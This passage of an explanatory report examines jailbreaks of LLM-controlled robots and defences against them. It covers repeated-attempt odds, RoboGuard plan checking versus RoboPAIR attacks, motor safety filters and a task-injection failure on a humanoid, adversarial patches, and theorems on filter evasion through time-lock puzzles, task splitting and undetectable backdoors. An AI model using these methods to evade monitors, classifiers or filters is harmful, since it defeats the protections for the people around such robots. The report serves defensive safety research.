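Even at a success rate of 4.4%, repeated attempts can make success likely. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.956^100, or about 99%. Sixteen attempts are enough for slightly better than even odds.

Anthropic's 4.4%, however, is the share of 10,000 different prompts that worked, and those prompts are not independent draws for a real attacker. If 4.4% of prompts always worked and the others never did, an attacker who picked one at random and sent it 100 times would still have only a 4.4% chance of success. Some goals may also be harder than others. If half of the forbidden tasks had a success rate of 8.8% and the other half zero, the average would still be 4.4%, but an attacker with one particular goal would have only about a 50% chance of success after 100 attempts. Sharma and colleagues found such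 differences among their ten questions. Four of the submitted jailbreaks worked on the hardest question, and more than 30 worked on the easiest.

Treating attempts as independent can also understate the attacker's chances, because people and attack programs such as RoboPAIR can revise a request after each refusal. Once somebody publishes a working request, the next person needs only one attempt.

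Suspending accounts limits the number of attempts. If a company bans an account after ten blocked requests, the attacker's chance of success in the simple calculation drops from 99% to 36%. With three accounts, the chance is 74%, and with ten it is 99% again. A ban therefore works only if new accounts are hard to get. A robot maker has an advantage because it can tie each account to the serial number of an expensive machine. But the ban punishes the owner even if a stranger made the requests.

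Monitoring may add protection that these success rates don't measure. At a success rate of 86%, an attacker usually succeeds on the first try and leaves no failures to notice. At 4.4%, he fails about 22 times on average before his first success, and each failure is a chance to detect him. Anthropic suggests watching for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and updating the classifiers if those users have found a weakness, but it doesn't estimate how much this would help.

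### Robots with old or offline models

Peng and colleagues warn that fast repair may not be enough when a single output can directly cause serious harm. Many robots can cause such harm with one output. Universal jailbreaks are a sensible measure for chemical weapons, where an attacker needs good answers to a long series of questions, but someone who wants a robot to push a person down the stairs needs only one harmful output. In Anthropic's public test, all 339 people it counted got past the first question and only four got past the last, although Anthropic may have counted only those who got past at least one.

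Jailbreaks also tend to make a chatbot worse at difficult work, but this protects robots much less. Cunningham and colleagues tested two ways of disguising requests to Claude Opus 4. Its score on a test of hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. Someone seeking help with chemistry would notice that drop, but a robot can block a fire door just by walking forward and sitting down in front of it.

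Some of the methods should still work on older robots. A separate classifier doesn't require a new model, so a university with a robot from 2024 could in principle put a 2026 classifier in front of the original model. A probe is harder to add because it needs the model's internal numbers, which only OpenAI has for the Go2. Developers also have to retrain the probe for each new model.

A probe would be attractive on a robot that runs an open model on its own computer because it needs so little computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. Battery life and delay both matter for a walking robot. A larger classifier would probably be safer, since Sharma and colleagues found that bigger ones caught more jailbreaks, but it may not fit on the robot.

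False refusals need more care on a robot than in a chat window. If an owner gives 200 orders a day, a rate of 0.38% means about three wrong refusals every four days, and 0.05% means one every ten days. Most would just be annoying, but a robot that refuses to let go of someone's sleeve is dangerous, so orders to stop, release or back away should never have to pass through the classifier. Sharma and colleagues tested only a chatbot with prepared questions, and none of these experiments measured whether a repaired model still moved a robot correctly.

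When a robot is offline, its maker loses most of what makes fast repair possible. The maker receives no logs, can't suspend an account and can't send a new classifier when someone finds a way around the old one. An attacker who speaks one request every 30 seconds can make 100 attempts in 50 minutes. If the model's weights are public, the attacker can also practise on a copy at home, and Davies reports that models with public weights were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

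A maker could give the classifier on such a robot an expiry date. After, say, six months without an update, the robot would switch off the AI mode and keep only the fixed voice commands and the remote control. Owners who bought the robot because it works offline would dislike this, so the maker should tell them before the sale and let them install updates from a signed file on a USB drive.

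## Experiments on protections outside the model

A classifier that reads requests can't detect who is standing in front of the robot. Other protections can take the surroundings into account because they use the robot's map or correct the commands to its motors. They are meant to keep a bad decision by the model from causing a harmful movement.

### How RoboGuard checks a plan

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a guardrail for robots whose language model writes a plan before they move. Ravichandran and Robey had both worked on the RoboPAIR study, so they knew which attacks RoboGuard would face.

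Before the robot starts work, its designer gives RoboGuard a list of the functions the robot can call and a few general rules. In the main tests, the rules were to respect privacy, avoid physically harming anyone and stay away from hazardous areas. During a task, RoboGuard also receives the robot's map, which lists the places the robot can drive to, the objects it has detected, and the place from which it can reach each object.

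A language model, which Ravichandran and colleagues call the root of trust, then interprets the rules for this particular map. They used GPT-4o both for this role and to write the robot's plans, but the root of trust never receives the user's request, so a jailbreak cannot directly influence it. It goes through the rules one by one and writes formal constraints, each with a short reason.

The constraints are written in linear temporal logic, a notation in which G means "always", F means "at some point" and ! means "not". If there is a person on the map, the rule against harm can become G(!goto(person_1)), so the robot must never drive to that person. The constraint for a doorway can be G(goto(doorway_1) → F(!goto(doorway_1))), so a robot that goes to the doorway must leave it at some point. This sets no deadline, so a robot that blocked the doorway for an hour and then left would still comply.

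The rest is ordinary software. It combines the constraints into one formula and converts that into an automaton, a diagram of permitted and forbidden states. It then traces the plan through the diagram step by step. If the plan ends in a permitted state, the robot carries it out unchanged. Otherwise, RoboGuard discards the plan and returns the constraints instead. Ravichandran and colleagues describe this as respecting the user's wishes as far as safety allows, but their published algorithm rejects a whole plan over one dangerous step rather than repairing that step.

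### How many unsafe plans got through

The team took the seven harmful tasks from the RoboPAIR study and worded each in ten ways. They tried all 70 requests on simulated maps of a laboratory, an office floor and an office park, adding and removing objects at random. This gave 210 attempts for each kind of attack.

| Attack | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
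| Plain request | 1.25% | 0.1% |
| Fixed template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared without RoboGuard | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, adapting to RoboGuard's decisions | – | 2.5% |
| The same, with access to the map | – | 2.9% |
| The same, with access to the constraints | – | 3.8% |
| The same, with access to both | – | 5.2% |

The drop from 92.3% to 2.3% is far too large to be due to chance. The smaller differences are less certain, since 2.3% and 5.2% of 210 attempts are only about 5 and 11 successes. The 0.1% must be a mistake or come from a different count, because one success in 210 attempts would be 0.5%.

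The adaptive attacks are a stronger test than most guardrails get, but RoboPAIR had only five rounds to get past the guardrail. Ravichandran and colleagues also report no tests with human attackers, and people did better than programs in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran. A patient person with a copy of the robot would probably get more than 5.2% of plans through.

RoboGuard also depends on the trusted model reasoning step by step. On the office floor, 4.3% of RoboPAIR's attacks succeeded with this reasoning and 12.8% without it. The rate without reasoning rose to 25.7% when the model's answers were also made more random. In one example, the model without reasoning failed to account for the person on the map, which made the robot more dangerous, and banned the doorway entirely, which made it less useful.

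On a real Clearpath Jackal, RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none of 35 with it. In one trial, the robot was asked to find a person and run into them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot had found somebody, RoboGuard added a constraint and blocked the next plan. Zero successes in 35 attempts is encouraging, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 8%.

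### What RoboGuard trusts

RoboGuard guarantees that the robot will only follow plans that satisfy the constraints, whatever the language model proposes. But the constraints can be wrong. If the robot misidentifies a person on camera as a coat stand, the map contains no person, and a plan to drive straight at that person passes the check. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly corrupted map would lead to wrong constraints, and they leave protecting the camera to other research.

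The guarantee also relies on the trusted model, the designer's rules and the robot's software. If the trusted model misinterprets a rule, the checking software will enforce the wrong rule. The map doesn't show anything strapped to the robot's back, only its surroundings. An intruder with full control of the robot's computer could skip the check, so patching code flaws is just as urgent with RoboGuard in place.

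All the harmless tasks still worked with RoboGuard, but they were jobs such as finding a seat or counting chairs, and none required the robot to approach anyone. In the examples Ravichandran and colleagues print, the trusted model banned every area with a person in it. This stops a robot from carrying a bomb to someone, but also from bringing them a coffee. In a separate disaster-response test, the robot could check on injured people, but the team had replaced the rules on harm and privacy for that test. A maker would need to test RoboGuard on its customers' real tasks before claiming that it doesn't make the robot less useful.

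### Filters that correct the motors

A safety filter sits between the motors and the software that chooses the robot's movements. It lets most commands through and changes those that would bring the robot too close to a forbidden state. It works the same way whether the command came from a conventional program, a jailbroken language model or a vision-language-action model.

Many filters use a control barrier function. An engineer first chooses a function h(x) of the robot's state x, such as its position. The function is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the standard condition for a command u to the motors:

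∇h(x) · (f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −α h(x)

The left side is the rate at which h changes. The term f(x) is how the state changes by itself, B(x)u is what the command adds, and α is a positive number that the engineer picks. The robot may move towards the forbidden region, but it must approach more slowly the closer it gets, and at the boundary it can't go any further. If the motors can satisfy this condition in every state, a robot that starts in a safe state stays in one. When a command breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the closest command that doesn't.

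For example, let h be the distance to the nearest person minus half a metre, and let α be 1 per second. A robot 2.5 metres from the person may approach at up to 2 metres per second. At 1 metre the limit is 0.5 metres per second, and at half a metre the robot has to stop.

The mathematics relies on assumptions that can fail in a real room. If the person walks towards the robot, the filter has to make the robot back away, but there may be a wall behind it. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues study this kind of conflict, in which no command satisfies both the safety rule and the limits of the motors, in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026). Momentum is another difficulty. A motor's force changes the robot's speed before it changes the distance to the person, so a rule about distance alone may not constrain the force at all. *Run Time Assurance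 for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points to extended versions of the method for such cases. With disturbances such as a slippery floor, the guarantee holds only for a relaxed version of the safe region, according to *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016).

Filters can also make a robot less useful. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses robots that get stuck short of their goal or keep moving in a loop. An owner whose robot often freezes in front of a chair is likely to try to turn the filter off.

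### A humanoid that collides despite its filter

In October 2026, Bao, Li and colleagues showed in *Not an Accident* that safety filters can fail on a humanoid even when nobody has hacked it. They tested seven filters, including some based on control barrier functions, in simulation and on Unitree's G1.

Each filter has a setting for how quickly the robot must get away from danger. If the value is too low, a fast-moving arm can hit an obstacle before the filter turns it around. If the value is too high, the motors can't do what the filter requires, and the filter finds no safe command. In one case, raising the value made a failing task safe, and raising it further made the task fail again. The filters also plan only the next moment, so they may avoid one obstacle by moving the robot into a position with no safe way out.

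Someone who is allowed to give the robot tasks can exploit this by adding one, without any special access. Each task is safe on its own, but the added task leaves the robot in a state from which its original task ends in a collision or a standstill. Bao and colleagues found such cases for all seven filters in simulation. They then tried one case per filter on a real G1, using only its upper body and a fixed obstacle, and saw the same kind of failure each time.

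It is unclear how often this would happen in a hospital or a warehouse. Bao and colleagues looked for situations in which the filters fail, and say they can't estimate how common these are. They assumed an attacker who knows the filter's settings, the room and the robot's next task, and they left out errors in the robot's perception. In the simplest simulations, the robot's arm apparently passed within 3 millimetres of the obstacle even without the extra task, so those situations were already close to collisions.

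The attacker may matter less than the paper's title suggests, because ordinary users could trigger a failure by bad luck. In situations already known to be vulnerable, extra tasks chosen at random caused a failure in 35% of trials. The paper's search program found 3,277 failures, compared with 1,760 for random choice. That is 1.86 times as many, which matches the introduction but not the abstract's figure of three times. The paper also gives the number of situations as 35 in the text and 40 in a table. The 1,760 random failures and the 35% rate fit 40 situations with 125 trials each.

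Bao and colleagues write that the filters are still in industrial validation and aren't part of any humanoid's default configuration. The study therefore doesn't show that a G1 is vulnerable as Unitree sells it, and there was no product to patch when the paper appeared. The paper's introduction does mention pilot deployments, and the researchers intend to work with the filters' developers to find and warn companies that may already use the filters.

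The most practical proposed defence is to forbid new tasks in the middle of a schedule. A maker could program this quickly, and it would prevent a stranger from timing a request to cause harm. But it would also prevent a nurse from asking the robot to pick up a glass of water on its way, and the normal schedule could still contain a bad sequence by chance. Another proposal is a monitor that stops the robot after a collision, but a humanoid that stops abruptly may fall on someone. A full solution would need a filter that looks ahead and always keeps a safe way out, which is an open research problem.

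This flaw falls between the two kinds of repair. It is in ordinary software, and an engineer can identify the setting responsible, but there may be no value that is right for every task.

### Robots without a plan to inspect

RoboGuard can't check a vision-language-action model because the model produces no written plan. Ravichandran and colleagues say such models need their own guardrails. The maker also can't assume the model will behave as it did in the demonstration, because small changes in the surroundings can make it fail.

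Most researchers test these models on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) found that seven models kept only 50% to 65% of their normal success rate when the images, instructions or movements were disturbed. Covering part of the view had the largest effect, reducing success to an average of 33% of the normal rate. Delaying movements reduced it to 48%, which matters for guardrails because their checks can delay the robot.

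Moving the camera is also a serious problem. Six models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) completed an average of 58% of tasks after a change of viewpoint, and the one that scored best under normal conditions completed only 40%. Image noise barely affected one model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), but moving the camera reduced its score to 9.8%. A technician who mounts a replacement camera at a slightly different angle could therefore cause failures in a robot that had passed all its tests.

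Training can reduce some of the failures caused by changes in camera position. In tests with a real robot, *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) raised success with new camera positions from 5 to 14 out of 30 on a task with a headphone stand. The same method succeeded all 30 times on a task with a laptop lid. Because results vary this much between tasks, a maker that repairs a model this way has to test each task separately.

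Changed instructions can be a more direct safety problem. When *Leap-VLA* (2026) gave its model a new task in a familiar scene, a typical failure was for the robot to do the task it had learned there instead. If an owner tells such a robot to leave the knife and take the spoon, it may reach for the knife anyway. An order to stop should therefore go straight to the safety controller, without passing through the model or any classifier.

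General-purpose models have similar weaknesses when they control robots. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's score fell by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the researchers changed only the wording of the instructions, and this was its smallest loss. Claude Opus 5.5 did best with poor images, scoring 0.76. These tests measure whether the robot finishes its task, so a low score usually reflects a failure such as dropping a bowl rather than an injury.

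### Defences against printed patterns

An attacker can cause such failures on purpose by placing a printed pattern, called an adversarial patch (unrelated to a software patch), in the camera's view. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that these patterns sharply reduced success in simulation and on real robots, even when the attacker had seen only the start of the task.

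*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defends a model without changing its weights. It ignores the robot's own arm and looks for another part of the image that draws the model's attention for no good reason. It tries blurring or painting over that part in several ways and keeps the edit that best frees the model's attention from it. Without an attack, OpenVLA, a widely used open model, completed 69% of its tasks. One attack cut this to 0%, and RECLAIM brought it back to 53%.

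The recovery is impressive for a method that needs no training, but a maker couldn't install RECLAIM as it is. On long tasks without an attack, it lowered the success rate from 50% to 30%. It doubled the average decision time to about half a second, and one in twenty decisions took almost six seconds. On another model, NORA, it raised success under attack only from 37% to 40%. Zhu and colleagues also prepared the patterns in advance, so an attacker who designed one against RECLAIM might do much better.

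*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence with a guarantee against attackers who know how it works. The defence runs the model repeatedly, covering a different part of the image each time, and compares the movements the model proposes. The covers overlap so that wherever an attacker places a pattern, up to a certain size, at least one cover hides it. If a proposed movement hardly changes when the defence adds a second cover anywhere in the image, the pattern can't be driving that movement, and the defence certifies it. The guarantee holds for any pattern within the size limit, whatever is printed on it.

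In simulation, one model completed 94% of its tasks under attack, all with a certificate. The test on a real robot arm was less convincing. The arm succeeded in nine of ten trials without an attack, four of ten with the pattern, and six of ten with both the pattern and the defence. Only three of those six successes had a certificate for the whole run. With so few trials, the improvement from four to six could easily be chance.

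A certified movement can also be unsafe, because the certificate shows only that the robot is doing roughly what it would have done without the pattern. If the owner asks for something harmful and the model complies, the robot can carry out the request with a valid certificate.

### What a speed limit prevents

A hard speed limit in the safety controller is much simpler than any of these defences. A moving robot's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, so a 35-kilogram robot carries about 39 joules at 1.5 metres per second and about 1.1 joules at 0.25 metres per second. The robot would gain the same energies by falling 11 centimetres and 3 millimetres respectively. The limit works regardless of what anyone has told the language model, as long as neither the model nor an intruder can change it.

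Even against injuries, the speed limit gives incomplete protection. A slow robot can still crush a hand against a wall. A humanoid of the same weight releases about 170 joules if it falls over and its centre of mass drops by half a metre, however slowly it was walking. The maker also needs to set separate limits on force and arm speed, and to build a robot that can keep its balance.

A speed limit also does little to prevent most of the harmful tasks in the RoboPAIR study. The entries below are judgements based on how each protection works, since nobody seems to have compared all three on the same robot.

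| Harmful task | Speed limit | Filter on movements | Plan check like RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run into a person | Much less energy | Stops the robot if it detects the person | Blocks it if the person is on the map |
| Knock a shelf onto someone | Helps a little | Helps if the shelf counts as an obstacle | Blocks it if the trusted model sees the danger |
| Enter a forbidden area | No help | Stops it if the filter has the boundaries | Blocks it if the area is on the map |
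| Block an emergency exit | No help | Only if the exit is a forbidden area | Helps, but may set no deadline for leaving |
| Carry a bomb to people | No help | Can only keep the robot at a distance | Only by banning areas with people |
| Find a weapon | No help | No help | Blocks it if the map names the object correctly |
| Secretly watch someone | No help | No help | Bans inspecting people, though the camera may keep recording |

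A robot limited to 0.25 metres per second can still cross a ten-metre room in 40 seconds, which is fast enough to deliver a dangerous object, and it can film someone without moving. The limit can make things worse when the robot is blocking an emergency exit, because it takes longer to get out of the way.

### The price in usefulness

The same speed limit makes a delivery robot six times slower, so a 60-metre corridor takes four minutes instead of 40 seconds. Few hospitals would pay for a robot that slow. It is better to let the robot drive fast in an empty corridor and slow it down near people. Safety then depends on a sensor that detects people, but the maker can have the robot drop to 0.25 metres per second when the sensor fails, so that a broken or covered sensor delays deliveries rather than causing fractures.

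A plan check is more useful on a robot that takes spoken requests from strangers than on one that repeats the same delivery all day. For the delivery robot, a fixed list of permitted destinations would be cheaper, and it wouldn't rely on a trusted model that an attacker could mislead. Another list could name places, such as emergency exits, where no robot may stop for more than a few seconds. To reduce the risk of secret filming, the maker could delete camera images as soon as the robot has used them for navigation. Owners who bought a robot to guard a building wouldn't accept that, so the risk would remain for them.

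After a jailbreak report, a maker can combine these measures in stages. Within days, it could lower the robot's speed limit near people, because this changes one number in a part it has already tested. It could then keep the lower limit while it tests a guardrail or a new model. Customers would complain about slow robots, but their complaints would also give the maker a reason to finish the repair.

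## What theory says about removing a learned flaw

A maker that retrains a robot's model will want to know whether the harmful behaviour is gone or only rarer. Testers can't tell, because they try only a tiny share of the possible prompts, so several groups have looked for mathematical answers. Most of their theorems are discouraging, but each rests on assumptions that fit some robots much better than others.

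### Rare behaviour and long prompts

A model that has learned from both repair manuals and crime novels may normally write like a manual, but a prompt that reads like a crime novel can make it continue in that style. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a theory. They describe a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a harmful part:

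P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P is the probability the model gives a text, and P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities its harmful and well-behaved parts give that text. The number α is the harmful part's share of the model before any prompt, so safety training should make it smaller. The number β measures how strongly an average sentence from the harmful part indicates that it came from that part rather than the well-behaved one.

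The theorem assumes that α is above zero, that the harmful part stays harmful after every possible prompt, and that its text stays recognisably different however long it gets. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). If the harmful part never averages above some negative score γ, then a prompt exists that brings the whole model's average below γ + ε, where ε is a margin as small as one likes. The prompt needs no more than this many sentences, using natural logarithms:

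(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The proof works because a prompt changes the shares of the two parts. After a prompt s, the odds of the harmful part against the well-behaved part are α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s). Each sentence typical of the harmful part multiplies these odds by about e^β, so enough such sentences make the harmful part dominate, however small α is.

The result suggests that retraining helps little, because the prompt length depends on α only through its logarithm. Experiments with Meta's Llama models suggested values of 5 to 20 for β and 18 to 30 for log 1/α. With a harmful share of one in a billion, a β of 10 and an ε of 0.1, the formula gives a length of 2.4 sentences. Retraining that made the harmful part another thousand times rarer would raise this only to 3.1. It might also raise β, which would shorten the prompt again. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was five times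 as large in a model with safety training as in the same model without it, but they offer the link between safety training and a higher β only as a conjecture.

Standing instructions help somewhat, because the prompt needed to overcome them grows in proportion to their length. In one experiment, a standard safety instruction delayed the bad behaviour by about one sentence. The model's own refusals also count as well-behaved text, so they make the rest of a conversation harder for the attacker. A maker could limit how much text its robot accepts, but this wouldn't have stopped the Penn researchers, who got the Go2 to obey by not saying what the movements were for.

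It is unclear how well real models fit the theory. A language model normally gives every text some tiny probability, but that doesn't mean it contains a separate part that stays harmful after every prompt. Nobody can extract such a part to check, so Wolf and colleagues used a copy of Llama 2 that they had trained to be disagreeable as a stand-in. Prompts generated by this copy made the original model disagreeable after about three sentences, as predicted. This supports the mechanism, but making a chatbot disagreeable is very different from making a robot push someone.

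### Judging an output by its meaning

A maker might filter the model's output instead of changing the model. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) proved that a filter that sees only the output can't reliably separate permitted from forbidden text by meaning. They assume that the model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code the user describes, and that coded text is as forbidden as the original if the user can decode it.

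The proof pairs permitted texts with forbidden ones. Any such pairing could serve as a code, so a soup recipe could be the coded form of something dangerous. A filter without the user's code would have to ban the recipe and, by the same reasoning, every other text, or else let everything through.

Real attackers have a harder time, because they rarely know in advance which texts to pair. They could use ordinary encryption, but that usually produces gibberish, which a filter can block without decrypting it. The strict theorem also doesn't cover filters that read the request along with the answer, as Anthropic's newer classifiers do.

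Codes are even less useful for getting harmful commands past a filter to a robot's motors. A person can decode a chatbot's answer after receiving it, but a motor controller won't act on a coded command unless someone has also changed the controller. A filter on motor commands therefore only has to judge commands that the robot can carry out.

Splitting a task into harmless parts is a more serious problem for robots. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of a malicious program made of individually harmless functions, which a user can request in separate conversations and assemble afterwards. They note that Isaac Asimov described a similar loophole in his laws of robotics, in which several robots each do something apparently innocent and together poison a person. With a real robot, the attacker may not have to assemble anything. They could order it to put a ball at the top of the stairs and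 then to turn off the light, and a filter that checks each order separately would approve both.

A filter that stores earlier orders could catch some of these cases, but not if the orders go to different robots. Checking the surroundings seems more promising, because it can detect the ball regardless of who put it there.

Restricting the output to a few permitted texts doesn't stop a determined user from extracting information either. Even if only two outputs remain, the user can ask for a forbidden text one bit at a time. A robot dog that could only sit or stand could in theory transmit a book this way. But the same restriction would make the dog much less able to hurt anyone, which is usually the bigger concern with a robot.

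### Filters that are weaker than the model

A filter has to use less computing power than the model it guards, or it would at least double the computation needed for every order. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that an attacker can exploit this difference. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, they constructed a language model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell from the harmless ones.

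The construction relies on a time-lock puzzle, a message that anyone can open, but only after a long calculation. A common version uses the number

r^(2^t) mod n

which means squaring r repeatedly, t times in all, and keeping only the remainder after division by n. Whoever created n by multiplying two large primes knows a shortcut. Everybody else, as far as anyone knows, must do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help.

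In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful instruction in such a puzzle. The locked instruction looks random, so the attacker can use it in place of the random numbers that a program uses to choose words when it writes ordinary prompts. The resulting prompt reads like any other. The model recovers the numbers from the prompt, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction, but the filter runs out of time before it can solve the puzzle.

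Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof is contrived. No robot maker would knowingly buy a model that searches every order for hidden puzzles. But they point out that contrived weaknesses have become real before, citing a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum that cost more than $60 million. That is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but it doesn't mean every existing model is vulnerable. Their conclusion that external filters can't make AI safe is stronger than the proof, which only establishes that some models defeat such filters.

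They also prove a result about output filters that applies only when the harm itself is hard to recognise, but holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. One of their examples is a long business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. They point out that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. For example, a few lines of code can reject an order to drive at 3 metres per second in a zone with a limit of 0.25. The harm in an order to take a box to the canteen may not be easy to recognise, because it depends on what is in the box.

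Filters that rewrite a suspicious prompt instead of rejecting it face a similar barrier. Here the proof depends on a watermark (a hidden signal in text) that survives the filter's edits. All these results concern filters outside the model. A probe like the one in Anthropic's final version works inside it, so it isn't limited in the same way, though it may still fail for other reasons.

### Backdoors that nobody can find

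A company that trains models for others could deliberately build in a harmful behaviour. For some models, the buyer can't discover this, according to Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank orders a model for approving loans, and the seller keeps a secret key. With the key, the seller can work out how to change any application slightly so that the model approves it.

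One version of the backdoor uses digital signatures, the technique that could also protect Unitree's firmware updates. The seller adds a small checker to the model. If part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the checker replaces the model's answer with whatever the seller wants. Only the holder of the private key can produce such signatures, so a buyer could test the model for years without finding an input that triggers the checker. This backdoor assumes only that secure digital signatures exist.

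Someone who inspects the weights might still notice the checker. Goldwasser and colleagues designed another backdoor that stays hidden even from a buyer who has the weights and the training data. The seller runs the normal training program but replaces its random starting numbers with numbers that contain a secret pattern. The buyer could tell these from truly random numbers only by solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The proof covers only certain small networks with a single hidden layer, so it is unknown whether the method works for a large language model.

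Extra training doesn't necessarily remove a learned flaw. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rebuild a network with one more layer so that it gives the same answers but ordinary training no longer changes it. A robot maker would presumably notice, because it couldn't teach the model anything else either. A backdoor that survived ordinary training while still letting the model learn other things would be more worrying, but the theorem doesn't show how to build one.

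An attacker who can only tamper with training data is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model through poisoned examples whose labels mark which inputs are triggers. If the attacker's examples are enough for the model to learn the trigger rule, then the same number of examples is enough for a defender's copy to learn it. The proof is simple, because the attacker's training program is itself a way to learn the secret rule. This held in tests on four language models, where the attacker couldn't install a rule that was too hard for a defender to learn.

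Kaneko assumes that the defender has labelled examples of inputs that do and don't trigger the backdoor. The maker of a robot that misbehaves after a secret word might get such examples from its logs, but only after the robot has misbehaved a number of times. The result also doesn't cover an attacker who changes the weights directly, which is the more relevant danger for a maker that downloads a model from a stranger.

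### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how to remove a backdoor without detecting it, just as people wash their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them, a comparison the paper itself uses. The method builds on research from the 1980s on correcting programs that are right most of the time.

A program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs can still be used to add reliably. To add x and y, a defender can pick a random number u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results, so that u cancels out. This uses the program three times, so the answer is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. An attacker gains nothing by corrupting the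 answer for one particular x and y, because the defender almost never asks the program to add those two numbers directly.

This works only because the structure of addition connects the answer for one input with the answers for others. Goldwasser and colleagues extend the method to tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a similarly regular rule. In the linear case, they query the model at random points on a line through the input and extrapolate from the results. The errors can grow with the number of input values, but the method needs no new training data.

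A few of a robot's learned parts may be this regular, such as one that converts a sensor reading into a distance. The part that decides whether an order is harmful isn't. Nobody knows a formula that derives the right response to "follow that person" from the right responses to other orders chosen at random.

### A guarantee for camera images

The strongest positive result concerns small changes to an image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any image classifier, show it many copies of a picture with random noise added, and use the most common answer. They prove that this answer stays the same for every change to the picture smaller than

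R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

In this formula, σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is the share of noisy copies that get the most common answer, and p_B is the share for the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, if σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

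The proof shows that, among classifiers with these shares, the easiest to fool has a straight boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If the attacker moves the picture by a distance d, this classifier's share for the original answer falls to Φ(1.28 − d/0.5). At a distance of 0.64, the share reaches 50% and the answer can flip. Flipping the answer of any other classifier with the same shares takes a change at least this large, so the guarantee holds however the classifier works inside.

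With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the distance is the square root of the sum of their squared changes. A distance of 0.64 allows a single value to change by 163 of the 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 values by about 5 steps each. Spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it is less than half a step per value, which nobody would see. But a sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each colour value by half the range has a distance of about 43, far outside the guarantee. Moving the camera slightly can also change almost every pixel.

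The guarantee reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, one version classified 67% of pictures correctly, but only 49% were both correct and guaranteed within a radius of 0.5. At a radius of 3, the highest share for any version was 12%. A robot would also have to run its classifier many times for each camera image.

Cohen and colleagues use Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, which can only give guarantees for changes measured by this one kind of distance. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), other researchers have found guarantees for regions of different shapes. CertVLA's guarantee against printed patterns is also of a different kind.

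These distances don't measure meaning. If a distant warning light that fills one pixel turns on, the change may lie within the radius, and the classifier will then provably give the same answer as before, even though the right answer has changed. Verbal commands are harder still, because words have no scale like brightness on which to add noise. Changing one short word can also change what the robot should do, as with "put the phone near the fish tank" and "put the phone in the fish tank."

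A stable answer can also be wrong. If a malicious seller has corrupted the model's answers for a picture and all pictures close to it, smoothing will return the corrupted answer. Smoothing neutralises a backdoor only when the trigger changes the picture by less than the noise can absorb, and a seller who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger.

### How much of this applies to a robot

The negative theorems prove that an attack exists, but not that a passer-by could find it. Wolf's prompt comes from a part of the model that nobody can access, although a trained substitute may be good enough. Ball's attacker needs a model designed to solve hidden puzzles, and Goldwasser's needs control over the training. Someone who meets a robot dog in a shopping centre has none of these. The hours experts needed to jailbreak the best-protected chatbots are a better guide than the proofs to how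 hard an attack is.

Real attacks can also be much easier than the ones the theorems describe. The Penn team took control of the Go2 without using cryptography or a theory of mixtures. A robot can therefore still be vulnerable when a theorem's assumptions don't fit it, and its maker should defend against these easier attacks first.

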